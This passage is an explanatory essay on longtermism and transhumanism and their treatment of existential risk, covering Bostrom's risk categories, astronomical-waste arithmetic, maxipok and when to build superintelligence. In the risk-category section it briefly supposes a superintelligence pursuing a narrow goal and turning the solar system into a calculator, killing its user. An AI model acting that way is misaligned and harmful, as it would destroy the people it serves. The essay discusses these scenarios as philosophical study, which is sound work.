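# Longtermism and Transhumanism on Existential Risk from Technology

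## What do longtermism and transhumanism claim?

Longtermism holds that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority. Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. Philosophers at Oxford named longtermism in the 2010s, about twenty-five years after a circle of futurists in California had built transhumanism into a movement. Longtermists and transhumanists did much of the early work on whether new technology could end human history or permanently spoil it, and many of them hold both views. One is the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper on "existential risks" brought that phrase into use.

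Longtermism and transhumanism address different questions. Longtermism is about whose interests count and how much, including whether a person born in the year 5000 matters as much as one alive today and, if so, what that means for decisions now. Transhumanism is about which changes to human life would be improvements. Someone can judge whether living for 500 years would be good or bad without taking a position on how much future people matter.

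### Longtermism, weak and strong

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. The existing label, "people interested in x-risk reduction", was clumsy and left out anyone who hoped to improve the far future by other means. He first defined longtermism as the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter more than anything else about those actions. He later used the word for a weaker claim, that the long-term future is one key priority among others, and called the original view "strong longtermism". His reason was partly tactical, since he guessed that most people would accept the weaker claim but resist the strong one. He also pointed out that an environmentalist does not have to think nature always comes first.

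In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a precise form of the demanding claim. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins at some distant date, say 100 years from now. This claim is about how good the options are, and showing what people ought to do takes a further argument, since someone might hold that duties to family or fellow citizens come first even where another choice would do more good.

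The case for longtermism is mostly arithmetic. Its benchmark for helping people in the near future is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, it uses the expected number of people still to come, which is an average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. Very large possible populations dominate this average. If humanity lasts another million years with 10 billion lives per century, 100 trillion people are still to come. Adding a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years raises the expected total about a hundredfold. Even with the smaller total, if each future life counts the same as a life saved, $100 spent on preventing extinction would match bednets if it cut the probability of extinction by one in four quadrillion.

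One worry is that nobody could know whether $100 had that effect. Greaves and MacAskill answer several worries of this kind, but they concede that their case may depend on a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities. A reader who won't let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a certain but modest one can reject the argument at this point.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard argument supports only the "minimal" conclusion that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put significantly more resources into reducing a few technological dangers, such as AI and engineered pathogens. That conclusion could be true even if the best opportunities ran out once the world was spending 2 per cent of its output on them, and even if the far future had no bearing on most decisions.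 On the "expansive" version, the far future settles nearly every choice, and would still do so after more than half of world output had been devoted to it. Much of the alarm about longtermism is about this version. Greaves and Tarsney think it may be true but consider the arguments for it far more speculative.

### Existential risk, and who counts

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship with surveillance so good that nobody could ever overthrow it would be such a loss, even if it killed no one. A nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be horrific, but it might not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt.

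In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp question what counts as "potential" in this definition. They interpret the most widely read work on the subject as measuring the loss against a future of maximal technology, whose enormous value comes partly from posthuman ways of living. (A posthuman is a being descended from or created by humans whose capacities far exceed those of present humans.) If they are right, anyone who does not share that hope has reason to distrust the definition. The objection is weaker against Greaves and Tarsney's definition of an existential catastrophe as premature extinction or some irreversible outcome about as bad. Their definition still requires judging which outcomes are about as bad as extinction, but it does not assume that a posthuman future is desirable.

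A person can fear existential risk without being a longtermist. If the chance of extinction this century is a few per cent, people alive today have ample reason to reduce it for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about how much worse extinction is than the deaths it involves, and they have two ways of counting the loss.

Suppose a charity can afford only one of two projects. It can treat 1,000 sick people, each of whom will gain 40 years of life, or it can help a remote island community survive. The present islanders will live equally comfortable lives either way, but without help they will have no children. If the charity helps them, 10,000 more people will be born there over the coming centuries, and each will have 70 good years.

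On an impersonal view, which counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on our choices, the charity should choose the island project because it would add 700,000 years of good life, compared with 40,000 from treating the sick. On a person-affecting view, which counts only how a choice affects people who exist or will exist anyway, the charity should treat the sick. The island project makes nobody better off on this view, because the 10,000 people would not exist without it and so cannot miss out if the charity chooses otherwise. The two views differ in the same way about human extinction. The deaths of eight billion people would be a small part of the loss on the impersonal view, but nearly all of it on the person-affecting view.

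The person-affecting view seems like common sense, but the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that its reliance on who "will exist anyway" creates a difficulty, known as the non-identity problem. A large change of policy alters who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other policy. On a strict person-affecting view, a government that runs down its natural resources therefore wrongs almost nobody in the distant future, because the people who inherit the depleted resources would not otherwise have been born, and few people are happy to accept that conclusion.

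Longtermism is still distinct from the impersonal view. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, notes that philosophers dispute whether adding good lives to the world is good in itself, and that Greaves and MacAskill have a second argument for longtermism that does not need this premise. It relies on improving how well future people live, given that there will be a great many of them, for example by averting a permanent dictatorship. Parfit's problem still bears on this argument, because averting the dictatorship would also change who is born.

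### Transhumanism, libertarian and regulated

The philosopher Max More named the modern transhumanist movement in a 1990 essay. His *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes human nature as "just one point along an evolutionary pathway", to which people owe no special loyalty. Posthumans would be free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, with greater intelligence, more refined emotions and a wide choice of bodily form. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* suggests that enhancement might also give people echolocation or the mathematical ability of John von Neumann.

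In his essay, More says that he does not think progress is inevitable or safe, and that he has no perfect end state in mind. He also denies that transhumanists need to share any particular forecast or timetable, such as those published by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, though they do share a direction. They have no common ethical theory. Many ground their morality in virtues, and others are utilitarians, most radically David Pearce, who wants to abolish all suffering. They typically agree that moral status depends on a being's capacities rather than its species, so a machine with a mind like ours would have the same moral status as a human. These views do not settle how much moral weight to give people who have not been born yet.

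Some definitions commit their users to even less. *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion*, which More posted to a transhumanist mailing list in the late 1990s, offered people who wanted no value judgement a definition of transhumanism as the view that we can overcome human limitations in the next couple of centuries. Someone who believed this and was horrified by it would count as a transhumanist, which is why the definition should include the word "desirable". *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World*, by the artist and theorist Natasha Vita-More, who heads the movement's main organisation, takes a more academic approach. It calls transhumanism a "mode of inquiry for examining human potential", something one practises more than believes.

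Transhumanists disagree about who should control human enhancement. According to More, they all support personal choice about technologies such as anti-ageing treatments and cognitive enhancers. Until about 2000 many and perhaps most were broadly libertarian, and More's own principles lean that way, favouring decentralised power and opposing "authoritarian social control". Since then liberal democrats, some of whom call themselves technoprogressives, have become just as prominent. The best known is James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wants elected governments to regulate enhancement for safety and ensure that everyone has access to it, whereas a libertarian would leave both to individuals and markets. In the Bungacast podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), he and the researcher Eli Sennesh discussed the limits of "bourgeois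 futurism" and what might replace it.

According to More, only the technoprogressives are likely to favour world government, in one scenario under the control of a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Some libertarians also like that scenario, but they picture the superintelligence as a guide or a local governor.

### Holding one view without the other

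*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a defence of longtermism, treats transhumanism as an optional addition that some longtermists have good reasons to support. The best evidence that the two views are separable is that people hold both, either one alone, or neither.

Bostrom holds both longtermist and transhumanist views. He co-wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* with 21 others (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Greaves and MacAskill cite his 2003 paper as a forerunner; it argues that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Bostrom is not a utilitarian, and the paper works out what utilitarianism implies. He still meets the weak definition of longtermism because he has spent his career working on the long-term future.

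The environmental philosopher Rupert Read is concerned about the long-term future but is not a transhumanist. In *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, he says that we need to plan for the seven-hundred-and-seventy-seventh generation, which at 25 years each is nearly 20,000 years off. He is scathing about people who call themselves longtermists, complaining in The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism* that they have captured the word for an "allegedly post-human" future and fail to take climate breakdown seriously. He would reject the label, but he fits the weak definition of longtermism better than many who accept the label.

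A clear example of transhumanism without longtermism is harder to find, because transhumanists seldom say that they do not care about the far future. The German philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner comes close. In *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, Nyholm describes him as rejecting universally valid moral principles and defending a negative freedom, in which nobody should stop you from using technology to pursue a good life as you see it. Sorgner may well care about future generations, but his argument does not depend on them, and it is hard to see how someone who rejects universal principles could tell everyone to put the far future first.

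The philosopher Émile Torres opposes both longtermism and transhumanism and, with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, treats them as parts of a single ideology. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for Current Affairs, Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10²³ people who might one day live in our cosmic neighbourhood. Torres says longtermists must obviously choose the second, because that percentage amounts to ten billion people. Strong longtermists who add up welfare impersonally are under pressure to accept this, but people who consider the far future one priority among several are not. Crary (2023) makes a broader objection, arguing that longtermism diverts attention from present misery and is a poor guide even to caring about people not yet born.

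### A shared history

The overlap between the camps can be traced to *Extropy* magazine, which More and Tom W. Bell started in 1988. Their Extropy Institute opened an email list in 1991, known as the Extropians list, where a small group argued about life extension, nanotechnology and machine superintelligence when hardly anyone else took these ideas seriously. Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, in 1998 as a broader home for the movement. In 2005 Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which made existential risk an academic subject and ran until 2024.

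Effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career, began in Oxford a few years after the institute and at first focused on global poverty. The two groups shared offices for years. Many effective altruists came to think that if distant strangers count equally, so do people who will live far in the future, a view they eventually named longtermism.

Over the same period, the emphasis shifted from the promise of technology to its dangers. More attributes this to success. Early transhumanists had to persuade people that any of it was feasible, and once more of the public believed them, they could turn to what might go wrong. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, gives a hostile reading, in which the talk of safety was a strategy and effective altruism was a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". The friendships and shared offices are documented, but the claim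 that there was a concealed purpose goes much further, and it fits badly with the case of the most famous person to abandon the Extropians' optimism.

Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the list in his teens and wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help build it. Within a few years he had decided that intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. He still planned to build a superintelligence, but turned to the problem of designing one whose goals would be safe for people, which he called Friendly AI. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he now regards that project as a failure because the field has moved to "black box" systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect, and he thinks alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend) is nearly impossible with them. In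 2023 he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

These reasons concern what an AI would do. Yudkowsky still does not think that ageing is good for us or that human limits deserve protection. In January 2026 he debated the matter online with More, Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, all of whom he had known since the list. More replied that there was a risk in not building AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do about the full range of human intellectual work). He said that everyone is already dying of old age and that AGI could help.

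## What do the two agree on about catastrophic technology?

Longtermists and transhumanists largely agree about how technology could ruin the future. Writers on both sides hold that the gravest risks come from things people build, and that some disasters would leave nobody able to learn from them. They also hold that getting permanently stuck would itself be a disaster, and that more advanced technology could make the world safer.

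The agreement is less impressive because the two movements have personal ties. Bostrom helped to write the *Transhumanist Declaration*, and the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. But the two men came to existential risk by different routes. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes coming to it reluctantly, after years of work on global poverty.

### Risk in the Transhumanist Declaration

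The declaration dates from 1998, but the current text is a revision that the board of Humanity+ adopted in 2009. It includes the phrase "existential risks", which Bostrom brought into use only in 2002, so Baily and colleagues almost certainly didn't write that wording in 1998. The third to sixth of the declaration's eight clauses deal with danger and what to do about it.

Clause 3 of the Transhumanist Declaration recognises "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies". It says these could lead to the loss of most or all of what we value, in drastic or subtle ways, and that "not all change is progress". "Misuse" doesn't cover every danger, since an AI could pursue the wrong goals without anyone misusing it, but the word "especially" allows for accidents too.

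Clause 4 calls for research, forums where people can discuss the prospects constructively, and careful deliberation on how to "reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications". It also calls for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". A libertarian and a technoprogressive could both endorse that, because it doesn't specify who would make the decisions.

Clause 5 makes the strongest commitment. It lists four "urgent priorities" that should be "heavily funded", starting with the reduction of existential risks. The others are ways of preserving life and health, the relief of grave suffering, and the improvement of human foresight and wisdom. A longtermist could endorse all four. But the clause doesn't rank them or specify funding amounts, so it doesn't help someone choose between a laboratory working on ageing and one working on AI safety.

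Under Clause 6, policymakers should take both opportunities and risks seriously, respect individual rights, and show concern for people everywhere. The clause also mentions "our moral responsibilities towards generations that will exist in the future". Read strictly, this phrase leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity died out, though the drafters may not have intended such a strict reading. Still, a transhumanist can accept the whole clause without counting those potential lives as the longtermist does.

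### Danger from technology, and no second try

Ord attributes most existential risk to technology. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. AI is the largest risk, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. He puts nuclear war and climate change at roughly one in 1,000 each, and all natural risks combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at less than one in 2,000 per century.

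We can estimate that the risk of extinction from natural disasters is low because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If they had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, our chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. We have no such record for technologies that are a few decades old or do not exist yet.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, makes a similar argument but cautions that our survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only people on a planet that escaped destruction can look back at its history. He still concludes that the greatest risks over the next couple of centuries come from advanced civilisation, because we are doing things that nobody on Earth has done before. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he did not specify a period.

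All these figures are personal judgements. The reviewer of Ord's book points out that a more sceptical way of handling unprecedented events could lower his estimate from one in six to one in 1,000. The ordering is more reliable than the numbers, because the risk from technology could be many times smaller than Ord thinks and still exceed the risk from nature.

Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them and then changing their habits. Bostrom argues that this cannot work for existential risks, because we would have no chance to learn from the error. Ord likewise concludes that we need institutions good enough never to fail.

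One of Ord's examples is the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships were trying to force to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Its captain, out of radio contact and unsure whether war had begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On the other three submarines in the group, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to launch. B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. A nuclear strike on the American fleet would probably have led to full-scale war, though even that might not have been an existential catastrophe.

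Bostrom counts the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, as an existential risk. Some people feared at the time that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but he still counts the test because people have to act on what they know at the time.

The declaration doesn't mention second chances, although its call for research and deliberation is consistent with the idea. Bostrom took the idea much further. He imagined a laboratory inventing a machine that could build almost anything atom by atom, including self-copying robots able to destroy the biosphere, before anyone had a defence. He argued that if a country refused to join a system of controls and persuasion failed, other states would be justified in using force against it. Many of his fellow transhumanists at the time were libertarians, and probably few of them were comfortable with this argument.

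### Bostrom's classification

Bostrom's paper sorts risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). Scope can be personal, local or global. A risk is "endurable" if the victims could recover or find a way to cope, and "terminal" if it would kill them or permanently ruin their chance of the kind of life they want. That gives six categories, and probability can serve as a third dimension.

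| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A broken leg | Death, or life in prison |
| Local | A flood in one city | Genocide |
| Global | A worldwide recession | Existential risk |

Moderate global warming and the loss of biodiversity go in the same cell as the recession. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would go there too, since humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom says that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, but he also describes the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres argues that this way of thinking gives people an excuse to neglect any disaster that humanity as a whole would survive. Using the grid does not commit anyone to neglecting such disasters, but Bostrom's language makes Torres's worry easy to understand.

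Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

Bostrom uses "bang" for a sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth. In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. In his rough ranking of bangs, the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in, and, in fourth place, badly programmed superintelligence. AI is at the top of Ord's list, which was published eighteen years later.

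In a crunch, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. A religious or ecological movement might take over the world, use surveillance or mind control to make its government impossible to overthrow, and block further progress. Civilisation might also collapse and fail to recover because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easy to reach. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

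A shriek is a future in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realizes only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. For example, the first person to have their mind copied into a computer might keep making themselves more intelligent until nobody could resist them. If they then stopped everyone else from doing the same, the posthuman world would reflect one person's tastes.

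In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses what we value. Bostrom's main example is evolution. Uploaded minds and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so natural selection among them would be fast. Those that used some of their resources for unproductive pursuits, such as play, would lose ground to those that only competed. The winners might not even be conscious. He suspected that the only way to prevent this was a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

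### Why stagnation counts as a catastrophe

Three of the four definitions in Bostrom's classification refer to posthumanity. Suppose ten billion people live in peace and comfort for the next hundred million years, with medicine and technology much as they are now and no prospect of anything more. Under Bostrom's classification, this is a crunch, and therefore an existential catastrophe, even though nobody suffers a disaster.

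The reasoning depends on the word "potential" in the definition of an existential risk. If posthuman lives could be much longer and richer than ours, most of humanity's potential lies in becoming posthuman, and permanently losing that possibility is a drastic loss. Bostrom counts this loss even when nobody is to blame, as in "technological arrest", where the transition proves too difficult. He also concludes that without technology we would have no chance of avoiding existential risk. This conclusion follows from the definition, so it is open to Cremer and Kemp's objection about what counts as potential.

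Ord's version requires less prior agreement. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a failed world with no way out. The definition doesn't mention posthumans, and he doesn't restrict "humanity" to our species. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the group Convergence Analysis, quotes a passage in which he includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to.

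One reason to fear being stuck, apart from enhancement, is that our current moral views may be seriously wrong. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from his book, Ord (2020) notes that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go morally, and points to the billions of animals in the modern meat industry. A world frozen in 1800 would have kept slavery, and some of its people would not have seen why that was wrong. Anyone content to freeze the world today has to hope that we have no comparable blind spots.

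Ord expects great change if things go well. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes him as writing that reaching our full potential "would likely involve us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", and calls him a transhumanist. If he is right, keeping humanity as it is forever would mean giving up all the flourishing that present minds and bodies cannot achieve. But he is in no hurry, and wants humanity to make itself safe first and then go through a "Long Reflection", a period spent working out which future would be best.

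The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, who defends longtermism, thinks this separates Ord from the Bostrom of 2002. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (Belfield, 2021) argues that people might finish the Long Reflection and decide never to become posthuman or leave Earth. Longtermists would not have to see that as destroying humanity's potential, since it would be one choice about how to use it. This seems right if later generations can change their minds. If the first generation bound all its descendants to its choice, the result would be hard to distinguish from the world government in Bostrom's crunch, however long people had deliberated.

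Some philosophers care more about a bad permanent future than about extinction. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the view that creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones is not good. People who hold this view might welcome a peaceful extinction, but they would still be appalled by a permanent dystopia. So people widely agree that getting stuck in misery would be a catastrophe. They agree much less about the comfortable plateau, and transhumanists have a reason to dread it that many others do not share.

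### Technology as a remedy

Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He proposed "differential technological development", or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Clause 4 of the declaration similarly calls for reducing risks and expediting benefits. Belfield calls differential technological development the more common longtermist policy, and agrees with its assumption that stopping technology altogether is very hard or impossible.

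In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He wrote that it has its own dangers, but that we will have to face those at some point anyway, and that getting it early would help with everything else. A superintelligence could advise on policy and design defences against nanotechnology, but having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

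The longtermist side has a similar hope. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the research on existential risk, said in 2021 that if we really get AI right, the other risks become "much more manageable". Torres, who quotes him in Current Affairs, calls this about as literal a *deus ex machina* as one can get, and reports that the view is common among longtermists. Torres is correct that a great deal depends on getting AI right. Tallinn's claim is about an AI that already does what we want, and he considers AI itself an existential risk.

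Even if a safe superintelligence would remove other dangers, the best order of development depends on how large those dangers are and how much safer AI becomes with time, and nobody has good figures for either. Suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a successful superintelligence would make nanotechnology safe. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both risks, and has an 81 per cent chance of doing so. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 90 per cent. But if nanotechnology carries only a 2 per cent risk, and the extra years of preparation halve the risk from superintelligence, waiting gives a 93 per cent chance of survival, against 90 per cent for building superintelligence straight away.

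### How far the agreement goes

Even people who want to stop AI share some of this hope. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, but they appear to want humanity to build it eventually, once somebody knows how to do it safely. Yudkowsky has said more than once that never building it would be a tragedy. Bostrom said the same in a 2023 interview, where he worried that growing fear of AI might stop anyone from ever building it, though he thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building it now would almost certainly kill everyone, so they consider the loss from a long ban small by comparison.

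That disagreement is partly about probabilities, but people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The acceptable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still has a better expected result than the alternative. Agreeing on the dangers does not settle that figure, which also depends on how much people value what they would gain by going ahead and what they would lose by waiting.

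The list also doesn't settle how fast to move. Every year brings another chance of a crisis like the one in 1962, so the risk of nuclear war builds up over time, which is a reason to hurry towards a safer world. But the risk from the first superintelligence comes mainly from building it, so there is reason to prepare for as long as preparation helps. Greaves and Tarsney discuss the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster economic growth would lower existential risk by shortening the dangerous period. They reply that growth could also bring AGI sooner, before the values of the governments and companies in charge of it have had time to improve. They find it unclear whether faster growth would raise or lower the risk overall.

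Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a reason to delay risky technology and a reason to hurry. He proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Followed strictly, it favours waiting for as long as waiting lowers the total risk, however many people die of old age in the meantime. But in his discussion of shrieks, he considers whether a desirable posthuman world would have to include as many as possible of the people alive now. On that assumption, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead. He adds in a footnote that the deaths then occurring worldwide, 150,000 a day, would be part of a catastrophe already under way. He calls whether to accept the assumption "a profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is valuable, and does not try to solve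 it there.

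## Why would a longtermist accept a long delay for a little more safety?

The future could be so long that even a million years of delay would use up very little of it, whereas an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all its value. Bostrom (2003) made this argument in *Astronomical Waste*, a year after he had left open whether a good future must include the people alive now. He concluded that utilitarians who count every possible life should prioritize safety, although his reasoning at first seems to favor speed.

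### From speed to safety

Bostrom starts with the unused energy of stars, which an advanced civilisation could use to support happy people. To estimate how many, he takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has about 10¹³ stars. He assumes that machinery around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

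His lower figure counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

These figures seem to make speed overwhelmingly important. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives, which no ordinary charity could match. Bostrom notes that many non-utilitarians should agree. They may think a good life requires friendship, achievement or a noble character as well as happiness, but the argument still works if they add up the value of lives and don't count a life for less because it comes later or because many other happy people exist.

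The conclusion reverses once we include the chance that humanity never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions might speed up or delay settlement by only years or decades. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the settled future lasted a billion years, or ten million centuries, with 10³⁸ lives per century, it would contain 10⁴⁵ lives. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then save 10⁴³ lives in expectation. A century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, so that reduction would justify a delay of up to 100,000 centuries, or ten million years.

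The exchange rate between delay and safety depends on how long the future is. The number of lives per century cancels out, so a critic could reject simulated people, or cut Bostrom's population a trillionfold, without changing the rate. If humanity would last only another 10,000 years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 100 years.

The acceptable delay also depends on the chance of success. If safety work raises that chance from *p* to *q*, and the future would last *T* years, the longest delay worth accepting is *T* × (*q* − *p*)/*q*. With a billion years ahead, going from 99 to 100 per cent justifies a delay of up to ten million years, and going from 49 to 50 per cent justifies up to twenty million. A delay sacrifices less expected value when the outlook is bad, because the postponed future is less likely to arrive at all.

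A minute gain in safety could justify the delays that people actually propose. A fifty-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one in twenty million. Bostrom concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

### People who are already alive

In the same paper, Bostrom gave different advice to utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. He estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He considered this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important, but not more important than everything else.

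That estimate assumes that nobody alive today will survive to benefit from space settlement. Bostrom thought this was too confident, given the poor record of technological forecasts. He would give at least a 1 per cent chance that a breakthrough, such as a way to halt ageing, will come in time for some of us. How much those people would gain is unclear. Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than many people of modest means, so extra resources may soon stop helping. But if longer lives and greater mental powers kept making people better off, some of us could gain billions of years of experience, and even a 1 per cent chance of that would be worth a great deal.

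People alive today could miss out on this if humanity destroyed itself or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict. Bostrom did not quantify this tradeoff until 2026, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which sets aside the impersonal question.

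### Is the future all or nothing?

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb from the year before, turns the impersonal argument into a guide for decisions. It works well if all the futures that avoid existential catastrophe are about equally good, but it can lead to bad decisions if some are much better than others.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives an example in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, with a 1 per cent chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 100 if humanity survives, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government because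 it removes the risk of extinction from these weapons.

MacAskill and Assadi separate an action's effect on the chance of survival from its effect on how good the future is if we survive. In this example, the government adds 1 point by making survival certain and subtracts 5 by making the future worse. Under Maxipok, only the gain counts. The government would be worth having only if the terrorist threat were above 5 per cent.

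A long pause in AI development could fail the same test. Suppose a fifty-year pause raises humanity's chance of survival from 90 to 91 per cent, but governments can enforce it only through permanent surveillance, which makes the future 2 per cent worse. The expected value falls from 90 to about 89. The fifty lost years have almost no effect on the result, so a longtermist should worry much more about how governments would enforce a pause than about how long it would last.

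A pause could also make the future better. MacAskill and Assadi suggest changing the timing of AGI, perhaps through international agreements or limits on computing power, so that humanity has more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions.

Maxipok would be a safe rule if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. One reason Bostrom has given to believe it is that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

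Another defence of Dichotomy is that the future's goodness may have a limit, which any decent future would come close to. If a hundred billion people were living freely and happily, at peace and with little suffering, few of us would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. But badness does not seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times worse. If only goodness is limited, even a tiny chance of the worst futures could make human survival bad in expectation, a conclusion that people who accept maxipok would hardly want.

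Or perhaps the best use of resources produces thousands of times as much value as almost any other, so that only a future devoted to it would be worth much. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They point out that even if it is true, different groups might divide the stars. The future's value would then depend on how much went to groups that used their share well, so the future could be anything from nearly worthless to nearly perfect.

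Forethought, MacAskill's research organisation, also published a short version of the argument, *Against Maxipok*. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that maxipok is a rule of thumb and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. The commenter also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than a tenth of the future's value and so would count as existential catastrophes. Another commenter thought that maxipok would be easier for countries to agree on, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future.

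These replies are a reasonable defence of maxipok as a rule of thumb. They do not defend it in the case of the world government, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Forethought proposes that longtermists work on any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. If the future lasts a billion years, a 0.1 per cent gain would make up for about a million years of delay, so someone who gives up maxipok still has reason to accept a long delay. *The standard case for delaying AI* disputes a different assumption, that a future belonging to AIs would have little value, and argues that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for our own species.

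### When waiting stops paying

Even a perfectly patient longtermist should not wait forever to deploy superintelligence, because the total risk from dangers such as nuclear war grows with every year we go without a safe superintelligence to prevent them. Ord calls these dangers state risks, and calls the one-off danger of deploying the first superintelligence a transition risk.

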